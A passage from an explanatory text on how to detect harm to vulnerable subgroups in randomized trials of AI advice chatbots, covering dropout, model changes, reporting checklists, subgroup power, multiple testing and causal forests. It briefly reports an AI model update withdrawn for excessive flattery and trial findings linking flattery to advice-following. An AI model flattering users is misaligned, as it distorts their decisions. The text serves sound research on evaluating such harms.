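In the UK trial, the 0.09 difference in well-being had shrunk to 0.02 two to three weeks later (95% interval from 0.07 lower to 0.04 higher). Both measurements were needed, because the one taken right after the chat would have suggested on its own that advice makes people unhappier, and the later one would have missed the dip. Even an hour of lower mood might matter to someone in a crisis.

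Some outcomes take much longer to appear. A person who leaves a job on a chatbot's advice may feel relieved after three weeks and be in debt after six months. This delayed harm could also fall on a particular group, such as people without savings, who would look no different from everyone else at an early follow-up. Researchers should base the follow-up interval on how long a bad result of the particular decision would take to become visible.

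Besides comparing averages, Luettgau and colleagues counted the individuals who had got worse. One count covered people who crossed the usual cut-off on a two-question screening scale for depression or anxiety, which can take a change of a single point. The other covered people whose score rose by at least 2 points. Neither count differed detectably between conditions, but with only about 240 people in the hobby group at follow-up, the trial could have missed a difference of around 3 percentage points. A difference that size would affect many people if millions used the assistant. The trial had even less power to detect harm confined to a small subgroup.

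### What a filter and a healthy sample leave untested

In the UK trial, a second model checked each of GPT-4o's replies before the participant saw it. The researchers had trained this model, a version of Llama 3.1, on experts' ratings of advice. If a reply looked harmful, GPT-4o had to write another. This was the right thing to do for the participants, but it means the trial tested GPT-4o with a filter that ordinary users don't have.

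The researchers later reviewed the replies that the filter had caught, and those they judged potentially harmful made up 0.09% of all replies. Without the filter, 22 people, or just under 1% of the sample, would have seen at least one. These figures don't include any harmful replies that the filter missed. The experts who rated the training examples had only slight to fair agreement about what counted as harmful, so the rate depends partly on whose judgement one accepts.

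Nobody knows what would have happened to those 22 people. Even if each had lost one standard deviation of well-being, the average over 2,302 people would have fallen by only about 0.01 standard deviations, far too little for the trial to detect. Finding no average effect is therefore weak evidence that unfiltered replies are harmless.

The trial also had too few people in serious trouble to show how they fared, and it didn't cover someone in a psychotic episode who talks to a chatbot for hours each night. Luettgau and colleagues recruited from the general population through an online panel, told participants to treat the advice with caution, and gave them information about mental health support. Most participants brought fairly ordinary problems. Of the few who rated their problem as very severe, 62% still said they had followed the advice, which suggests that people in serious trouble would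 act on what a chatbot tells them. The researchers acknowledge both limits and say that their findings do not mean AI advice is generally safe.

### People who leave

Dropout can hide harm in a trial because the people an assistant harms may be the ones who leave. Suppose 200 people who are behind on a loan get an assistant. It has no effect on 160 of them and lowers the scores of the other 40 by 30 points each, an average loss of 6 points across the group. If those 40 stop answering surveys, the data from the remaining 160 will show no loss.

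Dropout can also make an assistant appear harmful when it isn't. If people in the comparison group leave the trial when they are doing badly, those who remain will be doing unusually well, and the assistant will look worse by comparison.

In the OpenAI and MIT trial, only 981 of the 2,539 people recruited completed the study. The nine conditions ended up with similar numbers, which is mildly reassuring, but different kinds of people may have dropped out of each. For example, a voice condition could lose lonely people who find the voice irritating, while a text condition loses as many busy people who get bored. The results are best read as describing people willing to finish a month of daily tasks.

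The UK trial did much better, with about 95% of participants returning after two to three weeks and no sign that dropout differed between conditions. The researchers had raised the pay from at least £12 an hour for the first session to £18 for the second, a simple measure that more trials could copy.

In the trial by Sehgal and colleagues, 5.6% of the chatbot group dropped out, compared with 7.3% of those who read the AI message, 4.1% of the leaflet readers and 2.0% of the short-story readers, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. They repeated their analysis assuming that people who left had not changed their minds, and got similar results. This is a reasonable check on a claim of benefit, but it doesn't rule out harm, because it assumes that nobody who left had got worse. In the loan example, the same assumption would give each of the 40 missing people a change of zero, and the analysis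 would still miss the harm. A better check is to assume that the missing people did badly and test whether the conclusion still holds in each group that might be vulnerable.

### Keeping the model the same

A company can change its assistant during a trial without telling anyone, and the change can alter how the assistant treats people. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o excessively flattering.

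Changing the assistant during a trial can create a false difference between groups. Suppose researchers recruit members of the public from January to March and clients of a debt charity from April to June, and the assistant becomes more flattering on 1 April. Each group still has its own randomized controls, so both estimates are valid. But if the charity's clients do worse, the cause could be their debts or the new version of the assistant. An average over both periods could also hide harm from the new version.

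Luettgau and colleagues used a fixed version of GPT-4o, dated 13 May 2024, so the model didn't change during the trial. It was already 14 months old when the trial began, and newer models have since replaced it. Their estimate of how readily people follow advice may hold for later models, since it depends partly on people, but their rate of harmful replies may not. If researchers can't fix the version, they should record which one produced each conversation and recruit every group throughout the trial. In either case, they should fix the system prompt, any filters and what the assistant can remember, since these all affect its replies.

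### Moderators have to come first

Researchers often want to know whether an assistant harms people who trust it too much or too little. Asking about trust at the end of the trial can make an assistant that has no effect look harmful, even though participants know by then what they are being asked to trust.

Suppose half of the people in a trial are cheerful and score 70 for well-being, and the other half are gloomy and score 50. The assistant changes nobody's score. After using it, all the cheerful people say they trust AI and all the gloomy ones say they don't. People in the comparison group haven't used it, and their answers are unrelated to their mood, so the average score is 60 both among those who trust AI and among those who don't.

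| Trust reported at the end | Assistant group | Comparison group | Apparent effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust AI | 70 | 60 | +10 |
| Don't trust AI | 50 | 60 | −10 |

The researchers asked about trust after people had used the assistant, so people's experience with it sorted them into the table's two rows. This sorting creates an apparent qualitative interaction, in which the assistant helps people who trust it and harms those who don't. If the researchers had asked about trust before anybody used the assistant, both rows would have shown an effect of about zero.

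All three trials collected at least some of their measures too late for this purpose. Akbulut and colleagues asked about trust in AI and AI literacy after the chat. Fang and colleagues found that people who trusted the chatbot more were also more dependent on it, but measured trust at the end. The trial's "initial" scores for emotional dependence and problematic use were taken at the end of the first week, because people can't depend on a chatbot they haven't used. In the March 2025 version of the paper, people with high initial dependence ended up less dependent with the engaging voice than with text. Their initial dependence was measured after a week with one or the other, so this is weak evidence that the voice suits dependent people.

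### Which people got lonelier

Other characteristics in the OpenAI and MIT trial do predate the chats. Among people who started equally lonely, those with a stronger tendency towards attachment were lonelier at the end, as were those who avoided their own emotions. People who had used companion chatbots before the trial ended up more dependent on ChatGPT.

Because everyone used a chatbot, the analysis shows who did worse over the month, but only a comparison group could show whom the chatbot made worse. Emotionally avoidant people may get lonelier in an average month even without a chatbot. A characteristic can predict a bad outcome without changing the effect of the treatment, just as old age predicts death in a drug trial whether or not the drug is more harmful to older people.

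Starting scores can mislead in another way. People who socialised a lot at the start tended to socialise less by the end, while people who had socialised little tended to socialise more. Phang and colleagues suggest that this may be regression to the mean, as with the low electricity users described earlier, rather than ChatGPT harming sociable people and helping isolated ones.

### Users shape the conversation

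Randomization determines which assistant a person gets, but not what they discuss. A frightened user expresses fear and gets more reassurance, while a user who objects gets more arguments. Features of the conversation, such as its length, warmth or amount of advice, therefore partly depend on who the user is.

Akbulut and colleagues found that conversations in which Gemini appealed to guilt or fear were less likely to change people's beliefs and actions. Such appeals may have put people off, or the model may have used them when people were already resisting. Luettgau and colleagues found that people were more likely to follow advice from conversations with more flattery, but they warn that people who seek compliments may also be more likely to follow advice.

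Whether a person takes the advice isn't random either. In the UK trial, people who said they had followed it reported a rise in well-being 0.11 greater at follow-up than people who hadn't. In the hobby group the gap was, if anything, larger, at 0.17. Advice about a hobby probably doesn't help someone more than advice about a marriage or a career, so the gap more likely arises because motivated people both act on suggestions and feel better, or because participants give the answers they think researchers want.

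Adjusting for a feature of the conversation can bias even a randomized comparison. People in the OpenAI and MIT trial averaged 4.4 minutes a day with text, 5.6 with the neutral voice and 6.2 with the engaging voice. The March 2025 analysis adjusted for time spent and found that both voices left people slightly less lonely and less dependent than text did. But this adjustment compares someone who types for 6 minutes a day, an unusually keen text user, with a typical user of the engaging voice. If keen users tend to be lonelier, text will look worse than it is. In a revised version of the paper, Fang and colleagues report no significant effects of the assigned conditions and instead emphasise the link between heavy use and bad outcomes.

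Saved conversations can still suggest why a group did badly, but testing the suggestion means randomizing the feature itself, such as flattery.

### Reporting harm

Medical researchers have learned that a trial can measure harm and still not tell readers about it. According to Junqueira, Zorzela and colleagues (2023), in *CONSORT Harms 2022 statement, explanation, and elaboration*, published reports of psychiatric drug trials left out more than half of the deaths and suicides that had occurred. CONSORT stands for Consolidated Standards of Reporting Trials, a set of checklists that many medical journals endorse. The harms version asks researchers to:

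- define the harmful outcomes they will look for, and say how and when they will measure them;
- explain how they identified harms they hadn't planned to look for;
- give the number of people in each group whom they analysed for harms as well as for benefits;
- give the dates of follow-up for harms.

The guideline distinguishes systematic assessment, in which everyone answers the same questions, from non-systematic assessment, which depends on people volunteering that something went wrong. The UK trial used depression and anxiety scales, which are systematic, but its statement that no participant reported harmful or distressing content is based on non-systematic assessment. That is much weaker evidence, because a person who followed bad advice and was happy with it has no reason to report it. Volunteered reports are still useful for finding harms that nobody thought to ask about.

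Junqueira and colleagues also advise against calling a treatment "safe", because readers may take the word to mean that no harm can occur. The same advice applies to assistants. "We found no difference in depression scores after three weeks" is more informative than "the assistant was safe", and much harder to quote out of context.

CONSORT 2025, the newest general checklist, includes items on how many participants were lost from each group and why, and on the treatment as participants actually received it. For an assistant, the description of the treatment should include the model version, the system prompt, how often a filter was triggered and how much people in each group used the assistant. The Chatbot Assessment Reporting Tool (CHART), a 2025 guideline for studies of chatbots that give health advice, also includes items on identifying the model and reporting the researchers' prompts.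 CHART mainly concerns the quality of a chatbot's answers, so a trial that measures what happens to people also needs the harms checklist.

Researchers who follow these checklists report numbers for each randomized group, which is not enough to reveal harm to a vulnerable subgroup. If they expect that people in debt might do worse, they should also report how many of those people left the trial, how many deteriorated and how many were included in the analysis, with and without the assistant. They should publish these counts even when the differences are not statistically significant, so that others can combine them with results from later trials.

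## Testing subgroups chosen in advance

Researchers who suspect that an assistant harms people in debt can write this down before the trial starts, along with how they will define debt, which outcome they will measure and which way they expect the effects to differ. They then need a test that separates a real difference from chance, and for that test to work they need far more people than most trials have.

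### The interaction test

The usual method is to fit a regression with a treatment-by-group term:

$$Y = a + bT + cG + d\,(T \times G) + \text{error}$$

Here $T$ is 1 for people with the assistant and 0 for people in the comparison condition, and $G$ is 1 for people in the group and 0 for everyone else. The assistant's effect is $b$ outside the group and $b + d$ inside it, so $d$, the interaction, is the difference between the two effects. In the earlier example, where most users of a money assistant gained 4 points and those behind on a loan lost 6, $b$ is 4 and $d$ is −10. People often misread $b$ as the average effect, which in that example was 2.

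Finding a significant effect in one group but not in another doesn't show that the effect differs between them, so the difference itself has to be tested. The statistician Andrew Gelman gives an example in *The difference between “statistically significant” and “not statistically significant”*. An estimate of 25 with a standard error of 10 is significant, and an estimate of 10 with the same standard error is not. But the difference between them is 15, with a standard error of $\sqrt{10^2 + 10^2} \approx 14$, so it could easily be due to chance. Even p-values of 0.005 and 0.2 from two identical experiments are not significantly different, as Gelman points out in *It’s not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052* (2019).

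Brookes, Whitley and colleagues (2001), in *Subgroup analyses in randomised controlled trials*, simulated trials in which the treatment worked equally well in both groups. The interaction test wrongly found a difference between the groups in 5% of them, the expected rate. Testing each group separately wrongly suggested a difference in 7% to 66%, depending on the trial, usually because the effect was significant in only one group.

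### Why small groups need very large trials

Suppose that $N$ people take part, half of them get the assistant, and outcomes have a standard deviation of $\sigma$. The estimated average effect is the difference between two means, each based on $N/2$ people, so its standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2}{N/2} + \frac{\sigma^2}{N/2}} = \frac{2\sigma}{\sqrt{N}}$$

For a group that makes up a share $p$ of the trial, the same formula applies with $Np$ people, and for everyone else it applies with $N(1-p)$. The uncertainties of the two estimates combine, so the standard error of the difference between them is

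$$\sqrt{\frac{4\sigma^2}{Np} + \frac{4\sigma^2}{N(1-p)}} = \frac{2\sigma}{\sqrt{Np(1-p)}}$$

To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect with a 5% two-sided test, researchers need the true effect to be about 2.8 standard errors from zero. An estimate has to be 1.96 standard errors from zero to be significant, and the other 0.84 ensures that four estimates in five get that far. For an average effect of 0.2 standard deviations, this gives

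$$N = \left(\frac{2.8 \times 2}{0.2}\right)^2 = 784$$

For a difference of the same size between a group and everyone else, researchers have to divide 784 by $p(1-p)$:

| Group's share of the trial | People needed in total | People needed from the group |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3,136 | 1,568 |
| 20% | 4,900 | 980 |
| 10% | 8,711 | 871 |
| 5% | 16,505 | 825 |

A trial with only 784 people would have about a 13% chance of detecting this difference if the subgroup made up 10% of participants. Even if the two groups were equal in size, the chance would be only 29%, the same figure as in Brookes and colleagues' *Subgroup analyses in randomized trials* (2004).

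Smaller differences between subgroups are even harder to detect. In *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023), Gelman considers two equal groups whose effects differ by half the average effect. A trial with 80% power to detect the average effect has 10% power to detect this difference, and statistically significant estimates of the difference are on average more than three times too large.

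Recent trials of AI advice are too small for this purpose. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) studied relationship advice from personalised and ordinary chatbots. They planned for 380 people in each of three conditions, to give at least 90% power to detect an effect of 0.3 standard deviations, but 992 people took part in total. A comparison of two conditions would involve about 660 people. If a subgroup made up 10% of them, the comparison would have 80% power to detect a difference between the subgroup's effect and everyone else's only if that difference was about 0.7 standard deviations or more.

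Large reversals are an exception. If scores in the money example have a standard deviation of 20, researchers need 3,136 people to detect the average gain of 2 points but only 784 to detect the 10-point difference in effect between the two groups. The difference is easier to detect because one group's loss partly cancels the other's gain in the average but widens the gap between them. A trial too small to show whether an assistant works on average can therefore still be worth checking for a large reversal.

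### Recruiting more of the group

Researchers can also make the group a larger share of the trial than it is of the population. If they make a 10% group half of the trial, they need 3,136 people instead of 8,711, though 1,568 of them must come from the group instead of 871. Recruiting just 1,000 people from the group achieves most of this reduction, since they then need only 3,630 others, or 4,630 people in total. But if they can recruit fewer than 784 people from the group, no number of others will make up for the shortfall.

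The plain average over such a trial no longer describes the public, so researchers have to weight each group by its real share.

Over-sampling also exposes more people to possible harm, and they are the people the researchers worry about most. *The hazards of chasing subgroups in neutral stroke trials* mentions a similar concern, that trials sized for a subgroup may needlessly expose patients to an experimental treatment.

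### A stricter test for reversals

A significant interaction shows that two effects differ, but not that either is harmful. Suppose the assistant adds 8 points for most users and subtracts 2 points for users behind on a loan, and each estimate has a standard error of 2. The difference of 10 points is 3.5 standard errors from zero, but the loss is only 1 standard error from zero and could easily be due to chance.

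In 1985 the statisticians Mitchell Gail and Richard Simon published a test for qualitative interactions, or reversals. Gail and Simon thought that such reversals usually mattered more for treatment than differences in size did. With two groups, researchers can claim a reversal at the 5% level only if the estimates have opposite signs and each is more than 1.64 standard errors from zero. Hudson and Shojaie (2020), in *Statistical Inference for Qualitative Interactions with Applications to Precision Medicine*, give the p-value as

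$$p = \tfrac{1}{2}\,P(\chi^2_1 > t)$$

where $t$ is the square of the smaller of the two distances from zero, in standard errors, and $\chi^2_1$ is the square of a standard normal variable. In the example above, $t$ is 1 and $p$ is 0.16.

Miller, Molinari and Stoye (2024) explain in *Testing Sign Congruence Between Two Parameters* why a threshold of 1.64 is enough, even though it is lower than the usual 1.96. False alarms are most likely when the assistant clearly helps one group and does nothing for the other. The first group's estimate will then almost certainly pass the threshold, and the second group's will fall more than 1.64 standard errors below zero 5% of the time. If the assistant does nothing for either group, a false alarm requires both estimates to pass the threshold in opposite directions, which happens only 0.5% of the time. For the same reason, the test is poor at detecting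 reversals when both effects are small.

Judging by the published intervals from the Kenyan business trial, the low performers' loss was about 2.9 standard errors from zero and the high performers' gain was about 1.8. That gives a p-value of roughly 0.04, so the reversal just passes the test before any correction for multiple tests. The test also assumes that the estimates follow a bell curve, which is doubtful because a few very successful businesses strongly influence one of them.

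The result can depend on which test researchers use. Heller and Solari (2023), in *Simultaneous directional inference*, reanalysed the data from 1,260 breast cancer patients that Gail and Simon used as an example. Three-year disease-free survival was 16 percentage points higher with one of two treatments among women under 50 with few progesterone receptors, and 15 points higher with the other among women of 50 or over with more receptors. Across four subgroups, Gail and Simon's test gave a p-value of 0.088, while a newer test, from *Multiple testing when many p-values are uniformly conservative* (2017), gave 0.040. Researchers should therefore choose the test before they see the data. For yes-or-no outcomes, *Assessing subgroup effects with binary data* recommends also deciding in advance whether to compare ratios or differences.

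An evaluator who only wants to know whether the assistant harms people in debt needs the estimated effect in that group, with its confidence interval. They don't need to prove a reversal, in which the assistant harms this group but benefits others. Evidence of a reversal matters more when a company is deciding whether to keep the assistant for everyone else.

### Testing several groups

If researchers test ten unrelated characteristics at the 5% level and none of them matters, the chance of at least one false alarm is 40%. *Instrument for the Credibility of Effect Modification Analyses (ICEMAN)* (Schandelmaier, Briel and colleagues, 2020) describes a large aspirin trial whose investigators showed this problem by splitting patients by star sign. Aspirin seemed slightly harmful to those born under Gemini or Libra and very helpful to everyone else.

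Other false alarms are harder to recognise. Investigators in a trial of surgery on narrowed neck arteries tested more than 20 characteristics and concluded that patients on low-dose aspirin benefited less. A later trial assigned the aspirin dose at random and found the opposite.

Researchers who run five tests can correct for multiple testing with the Bonferroni method, which divides the 5% threshold by five. Holm's method uses the same threshold for the smallest p-value, relaxes it for each larger one, and stops at the first p-value that fails. Both methods keep the chance of even one false alarm at 5% or less. The Benjamini–Hochberg method instead limits the expected share of false alarms among the significant results. Researchers find the largest p-value that is within the limit for its rank, then count it and every smaller one as significant.

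| p-value | Bonferroni limit | Holm limit | Benjamini–Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.004 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| 0.012 | 0.010 | 0.0125 | 0.020 |
| 0.021 | 0.010 | 0.017 | 0.030 |
| 0.038 | 0.010 | 0.025 | 0.040 |
| 0.300 | 0.010 | 0.050 | 0.050 |

Of these five p-values, one is significant under Bonferroni, two under Holm and four under Benjamini–Hochberg. Benjamini–Hochberg seems better for deciding which groups to study further, and Holm for claims that a company will act on directly.

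All of these corrections make real harm harder to detect. With a Bonferroni correction for five tests, the trial that needed 8,700 people to study a 10% group would need about 13,000. It is usually better to test two or three groups chosen for good reasons than to test fifteen and correct for them. It is also usually better to publish the uncorrected results alongside the corrected ones.

### Partial pooling

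Estimates for small groups are noisy, so the most extreme ones tend to be exaggerated. A multilevel model reduces this problem by pulling each group's estimate towards the overall effect, which statisticians call partial pooling or shrinkage. As the FDA's *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026), a draft guidance from the US drug regulator, explains, the result in a simple model is a weighted average:

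$$\text{pooled estimate} = w \times \text{group estimate} + (1 - w) \times \text{overall estimate}$$

The weight $w$ is $\tau^2 / (\tau^2 + s^2)$, where $s$ is the standard error of the group's estimate and $\tau$ is how much the true effects typically vary between groups. The FDA cites a trial of the diabetes drug liraglutide in which this kind of model helped clarify whether the drug's effect differed between four regions of the world.

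Partial pooling can also hide harm. Suppose people behind on a loan appear to lose 6 points, with a standard error of 4 points, the overall effect is +2 points, and $\tau$ is 3 points. Then $w$ is 0.36, and the pooled estimate is a loss of only 0.9 points. With a standard error of 1.5 points, $w$ would be 0.8 and the pooled loss would be 4.4 points.

The smaller figure is reasonable if nobody had reason to expect this group to differ from the others. *Bayesian shrinkage methods*, by Bornkamp, Best and colleagues, recommends the approach for subgroups without strong prior evidence of a larger or smaller effect. A group chosen because earlier studies suggested harm doesn't fit that description. For such a group, researchers should at least report the unpooled estimate next to the pooled one and show how the pooled estimate changes with $\tau$.

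### Judging whether a difference is credible

A p-value isn't enough to decide whether to believe a subgroup claim. In *Development of the Instrument to assess the Credibility of Effect Modification Analyses* (2020), Schandelmaier and colleagues describe how they built the ICEMAN checklist from a survey of earlier criteria, discussions among experts and tests with 17 users. For a single trial, it has five questions:

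- Did the researchers correctly predict the direction of the difference?
- Does earlier evidence support it?
- Does an interaction test suggest that chance is an unlikely explanation?
- Did they test only a few characteristics, or correct for the number?
- If the characteristic is a continuous scale, did they avoid arbitrary cut-off points?

The Kenyan trial does well on the last two questions, because the researchers tested only three characteristics and had planned to split the owners at the median. It does worse on the others. The low performers' loss surprised the researchers and contradicted earlier experiments. The interval for the difference implies a p-value of about 0.01, which just misses the cutoff for ICEMAN's two more convincing categories. The overall rating would probably be "low", or at best "moderate". A "low" rating corresponds to a 25–50% chance that the difference is real.

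These percentages are rough. Schandelmaier and colleagues call their thresholds arbitrary and say there may never be enough data to check the ratings, because researchers rarely try to replicate subgroup findings.

For a claim with low credibility, the manual recommends using the overall result for every subgroup while noting the uncertainty. In Kenya, this would mean assuming that the assistant makes little difference to struggling shopkeepers, although the best direct estimate is an 8% loss of revenue or profit. This seems like the wrong default when the concern is harm. ICEMAN is for judging claims that a difference exists, and its developers say that claims of no difference would need other criteria.

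### Failing to find harm is not evidence of safety

In a trial of 784 people, a 10% group has about 78 members, and the standard error of the estimated effect on them is 0.23 standard deviations. If the estimate is zero, the 95% interval runs from −0.44 to +0.44. A company could truthfully report finding no significant harm in this group, even though the assistant might be doing more than twice as much harm as the average benefit the trial was designed to detect.

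*Statistical aspects of prognostic factor studies in oncology* (Simon and Altman, 1994) makes the same point about cancer patients and recommends confidence intervals over significance tests. In an evaluation of an assistant, the most useful number is the most harmful effect within the interval. "We cannot rule out a loss of 0.44 standard deviations among people in debt" is much more informative than "we found no significant harm".

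No trial can show that an effect is exactly zero, so researchers who want evidence of safety have to decide before the trial how large a loss would be tolerable. This limit is called the non-inferiority margin. They might set it at 0.2 standard deviations for each vulnerable group, and clear the assistant for a group only if the whole 95% interval for the effect lies above −0.2. With too few people from a group, the interval will be too wide to meet this rule, so the company has a reason to recruit more of them.

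If the assistant truly has no effect on a group, researchers need 784 people from that group to give it an 80% chance of passing the test. If it helps them by 0.1 standard deviations, about 350 are enough. If the assistant must pass in every group, a harmless one will often fail. With five separate groups and an 80% chance of passing in each, it would pass in all five only a third of the time.

Choosing the margin is difficult because one that is too wide can pass a harmful assistant. Among the Kenyan low performers, the interval ran from −0.15 to −0.03, so the assistant would have passed with a margin of 0.2 even though the harm was statistically significant. On the trial's scale, that margin means losing nearly a fifth of revenue or profit, which few shopkeepers would tolerate. Researchers should therefore set margins in units that matter to the people affected, such as shillings per month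 or missed payments, and preferably ask some of them what loss they would accept.

### The cost of false alarms

One objection to lenient standards for evidence of harm is that false alarms also hurt people. Schandelmaier and colleagues describe an early trial in which aspirin appeared to prevent strokes in men but not in women. For years, many doctors withheld aspirin from women with cerebrovascular disease, until later studies failed to confirm the difference. A company that blocks AI money advice for people in debt because of one weak result could do similar harm, especially to those who can't afford a human adviser.

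False alarms can outnumber real findings in subgroup tests. Burke et al. (2015) use Bayes's rule to show that the credibility of a subgroup result depends on the test's power and on how likely the difference was beforehand. Suppose researchers test 1,000 possible differences, of which 100 are real, with 29% power and a 5% significance threshold. They will find 29 of the real differences and raise 45 false alarms. With a 10% threshold, they will find about 40 real differences and raise 90 false alarms, so the looser threshold adds about 11 real findings and 45 false alarms.

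This is a good argument against testing many groups without a reason and restricting the assistant whenever one appears to be harmed. The argument is weaker when researchers chose a group because earlier evidence pointed to harm, since the difference is then more likely to be real. Its strength also depends on how a company responds to an apparent harm. Weaker evidence can justify running a second trial in the affected group or adding a warning, because these burden users much less than withdrawing the advice.

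## How a causal forest finds groups with different effects

Researchers can plan to test a group only if somebody has thought of it. For example, an assistant might harm people who are both high in trait reactance and new to AI, a combination that nobody suspected before the trial. With 20 yes-or-no characteristics, there are 760 groups defined by a pair of answers, far too many to test one by one. A causal forest grows many decision trees and combines them to search for the characteristics with which an effect varies.

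The method developed over three papers. Athey and Imbens (2015) grew a single tree in *Recursive Partitioning for Heterogeneous Causal Effects*. Wager and Athey (2015) averaged many trees in *Estimation and Inference of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects using Random Forests* and worked out when the results support confidence intervals. The version in grf, a free and widely used software package, comes from *Generalized Random Forests* (Athey, Tibshirani and Wager, 2016).

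### Why predicting outcomes is not enough

Nobody can observe one person's outcome in both conditions, so the data contain no individual effects of an assistant to train a model on or check its predictions against. A model that predicts house prices, by contrast, can be trained on past sales and checked against other sales.

A model that predicts people's scores, rather than the assistant's effect on those scores, can pick out the wrong people. Suppose people in debt score 40 for financial security with or without the assistant, while retired people score 80 without it and 74 with it. Choosing the people with the lowest predicted scores would flag those in debt, whom the assistant doesn't affect, and miss the retired people it harms. Similarly, in a trial of reminders to renew student financial aid, *Machine Learning Who to Nudge* (Athey, Keleher and Spiess, 2024) found that sending reminders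 first to the students least likely to renew was a poor strategy, because the reminders helped other students more.

A researcher could instead train one model on people with the assistant and another on the comparison group, then subtract one prediction from the other. But both models will concentrate on whatever predicts scores, such as income, and may ignore a trait that has little to do with scores and a lot to do with the effect. In simulations by Athey and Imbens, trees that split people by how well the split predicted outcomes had 1.5 to 2.1 times the squared error of trees that split them by effect. (The simulations included traits that affected outcomes but not effects, which put the outcome-based trees at a disadvantage.)

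### One tree and one split

A causal tree sorts participants into groups with a series of yes-or-no questions about them. Because the assistant was assigned at random, the people in each group who got it can be compared with those who didn't, and the difference between their mean scores estimates the assistant's effect on people of that kind.

Suppose 400 people take part in a trial, half of them with the assistant, and the average effect is +2.5 points. The algorithm could divide them first by trait reactance or by age:

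| Split | First group | Second group | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trait reactance | 300 low scorers, effect +4 | 100 high scorers, effect −2 | 6.75 |
| Age | 200 younger people, effect +2.6 | 200 older people, effect +2.4 | 0.01 |

The score for a split is

$$\frac{n_1 n_2}{n^2}\,(\hat\tau_1 - \hat\tau_2)^2$$

where $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the sizes of the two groups, $n$ is their total, and $\hat\tau_1$ and $\hat\tau_2$ are the estimated effects. For trait reactance this gives $0.1875 \times 6^2 = 6.75$, and for age it gives $0.25 \times 0.2^2 = 0.01$. The algorithm compares the available characteristics and cut-off points, makes the split with the highest score, and then repeats the search inside each new group until the groups would become too small.

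The score is the variance of the estimated effects between the two groups. The total variation in people's effects is fixed, so when more of it lies between the groups, less remains within them, and each group's average describes its members better. Calculating new effects for every possible split would be slow, so grf instead gives each participant a number for how far they pull the estimated effect up or down, then looks for the split that best separates high numbers from low ones.

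The score doesn't depend on whether anyone is harmed. If the two reactance groups had effects of +10 and +4, the split would also score 6.75. A causal tree therefore searches for any difference in effects, while the Quint software searches for reversals.

### Separate data for splitting and estimating

A split can get a high score by luck. If outcomes have a standard deviation of 20, a characteristic unrelated to the effect will still score 4 on average in a trial of 400 people, so 6.75 is not strong evidence. If the algorithm tries 20 characteristics that are unrelated to each other and to the effect, and each divides people in half, the best one will typically score about 18. That corresponds to an apparent difference in effect of 8.5 points, all of it due to chance.

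Athey and Imbens deal with this by randomly dividing the participants in two. The algorithm uses one half to choose the splits and the other half to estimate the effects in the resulting groups. They call this honesty. If a split was a fluke in the first half, the second half is equally likely to show a difference in either direction, so the exaggeration disappears on average. In their simulations, 90% confidence intervals from honest causal trees contained the true effect 89% to 90% of the time. When the algorithm used the same data for both steps, the figure was 80% to 85%.

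Honesty leaves less data for choosing the splits and for estimating the effects. In the same simulations, trees that used all the data for both had squared errors 7% to 24% smaller. Hou and Fernández-Loría (2025), in *Honesty in Causal Forests*, compared forests on 7,500 benchmark datasets and found that honest ones could need up to 27% more data to be equally accurate. Honesty reduced accuracy most when effects differed substantially and the dataset was large enough to detect the differences.

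They also give an example relevant to detecting harm. A treatment helps people with a certain trait and harms everyone else by the same amount, and a tree is allowed only one split. Splitting on that trait separates the people who are helped from those who are harmed, while splitting on anything else produces two groups that each have an average effect of zero. An honest tree has less data for choosing the split, so it picks the wrong trait more often. If the true effect on the harmed group is −5 and honest trees find the right trait 70% of the time, the estimate for that group will average −3.5.

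Honesty therefore makes a false finding of harm less likely, but it can understate real harm. This trade-off seems worthwhile when researchers plan to publish an estimate of how much a group loses. The case for honesty is weaker when they only want a shortlist of groups for a second trial, since the new data will show which findings were due to chance.

### From many trees to a set of weights

A single tree is unstable. A few different participants could change its first split, and with it everything below. A forest reduces this problem by growing many trees:

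1. Draw a random subsample of the participants, such as half of them.
2. Divide the subsample randomly into two halves.
3. Use the first half to grow a tree, considering only a random selection of characteristics at each split.
4. Sort the second half into the tree's final groups, which statisticians call leaves.
5. Repeat with a new subsample, usually thousands of times.

The random selection in step 3 makes the trees differ from one another, which matters because averaging helps little if every tree makes the same mistakes. Wager and Athey also point out that honesty doesn't waste data, because the algorithm redraws the halves for each tree. A participant whose data helps choose the splits in one tree will help estimate effects in another.

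Wager and Athey estimated the effect on a given kind of person by averaging the estimates from all the trees. Athey, Tibshirani and Wager instead use the trees to measure how closely each participant resembles her. Participant $i$ gets the weight

$$\alpha_i(x) = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B} \frac{\mathbf{1}\{i \text{ is in } L_b(x)\}}{|L_b(x)|}$$

where $B$ is the number of trees and $L_b(x)$ is the set of participants who share a leaf in tree $b$ with a person who has characteristics $x$.

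For example, suppose a forest has four trees, and we want to know how much weight to give Tom when estimating the effect on people like Maria. In the first tree, Maria's leaf contains 10 participants including Tom, so he gets 1/10. In the second, it contains 5 including Tom, so he gets 1/5. In the other two trees, he is in a different leaf and gets 0. His weight is the average, $(0.1 + 0.2 + 0 + 0)/4 = 0.075$. The weights of all the participants add up to 1.

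The trees in a causal forest mostly split on characteristics that seem to matter to the effect, so differences on other characteristics count for less in finding people like Maria. A simpler method is to look for the participants closest to her on every characteristic at once, but this can count two people as very different because of their height or favourite sport, which have no bearing on the effect. Wager and Athey simulated trials of 5,000 people in which the effect depended on two of eight characteristics. The forest's mean squared error was 0.03, compared with 0.21 for the better of two versions of the simpler method.

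### Comparing people with what their traits predict

The last step is to compare outcomes among the people who resemble Maria. There may not be many of them, and those who got the assistant may have been better off to begin with, purely by luck. The forest therefore compares each person's score with the score that someone with the same characteristics would be expected to have, averaged over both conditions. Suppose four participants have equal weight:

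| Participant | Condition | Expected score | Actual score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Assistant | 70 | 66 | −4 |
| B | Assistant | 50 | 48 | −2 |
| C | Comparison | 60 | 63 | +3 |
| D | Comparison | 40 | 41 | +1 |

The assistant's estimated effect is −5 points, because the two people with the assistant scored an average of 3 points below their expected scores, while the other two scored 2 points above theirs. The first pair still had the higher raw average, 57 compared with 52, because their expected scores were higher.

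The general formula is a weighted regression of one set of residuals on another, a residual being the gap between an actual value and a predicted one:

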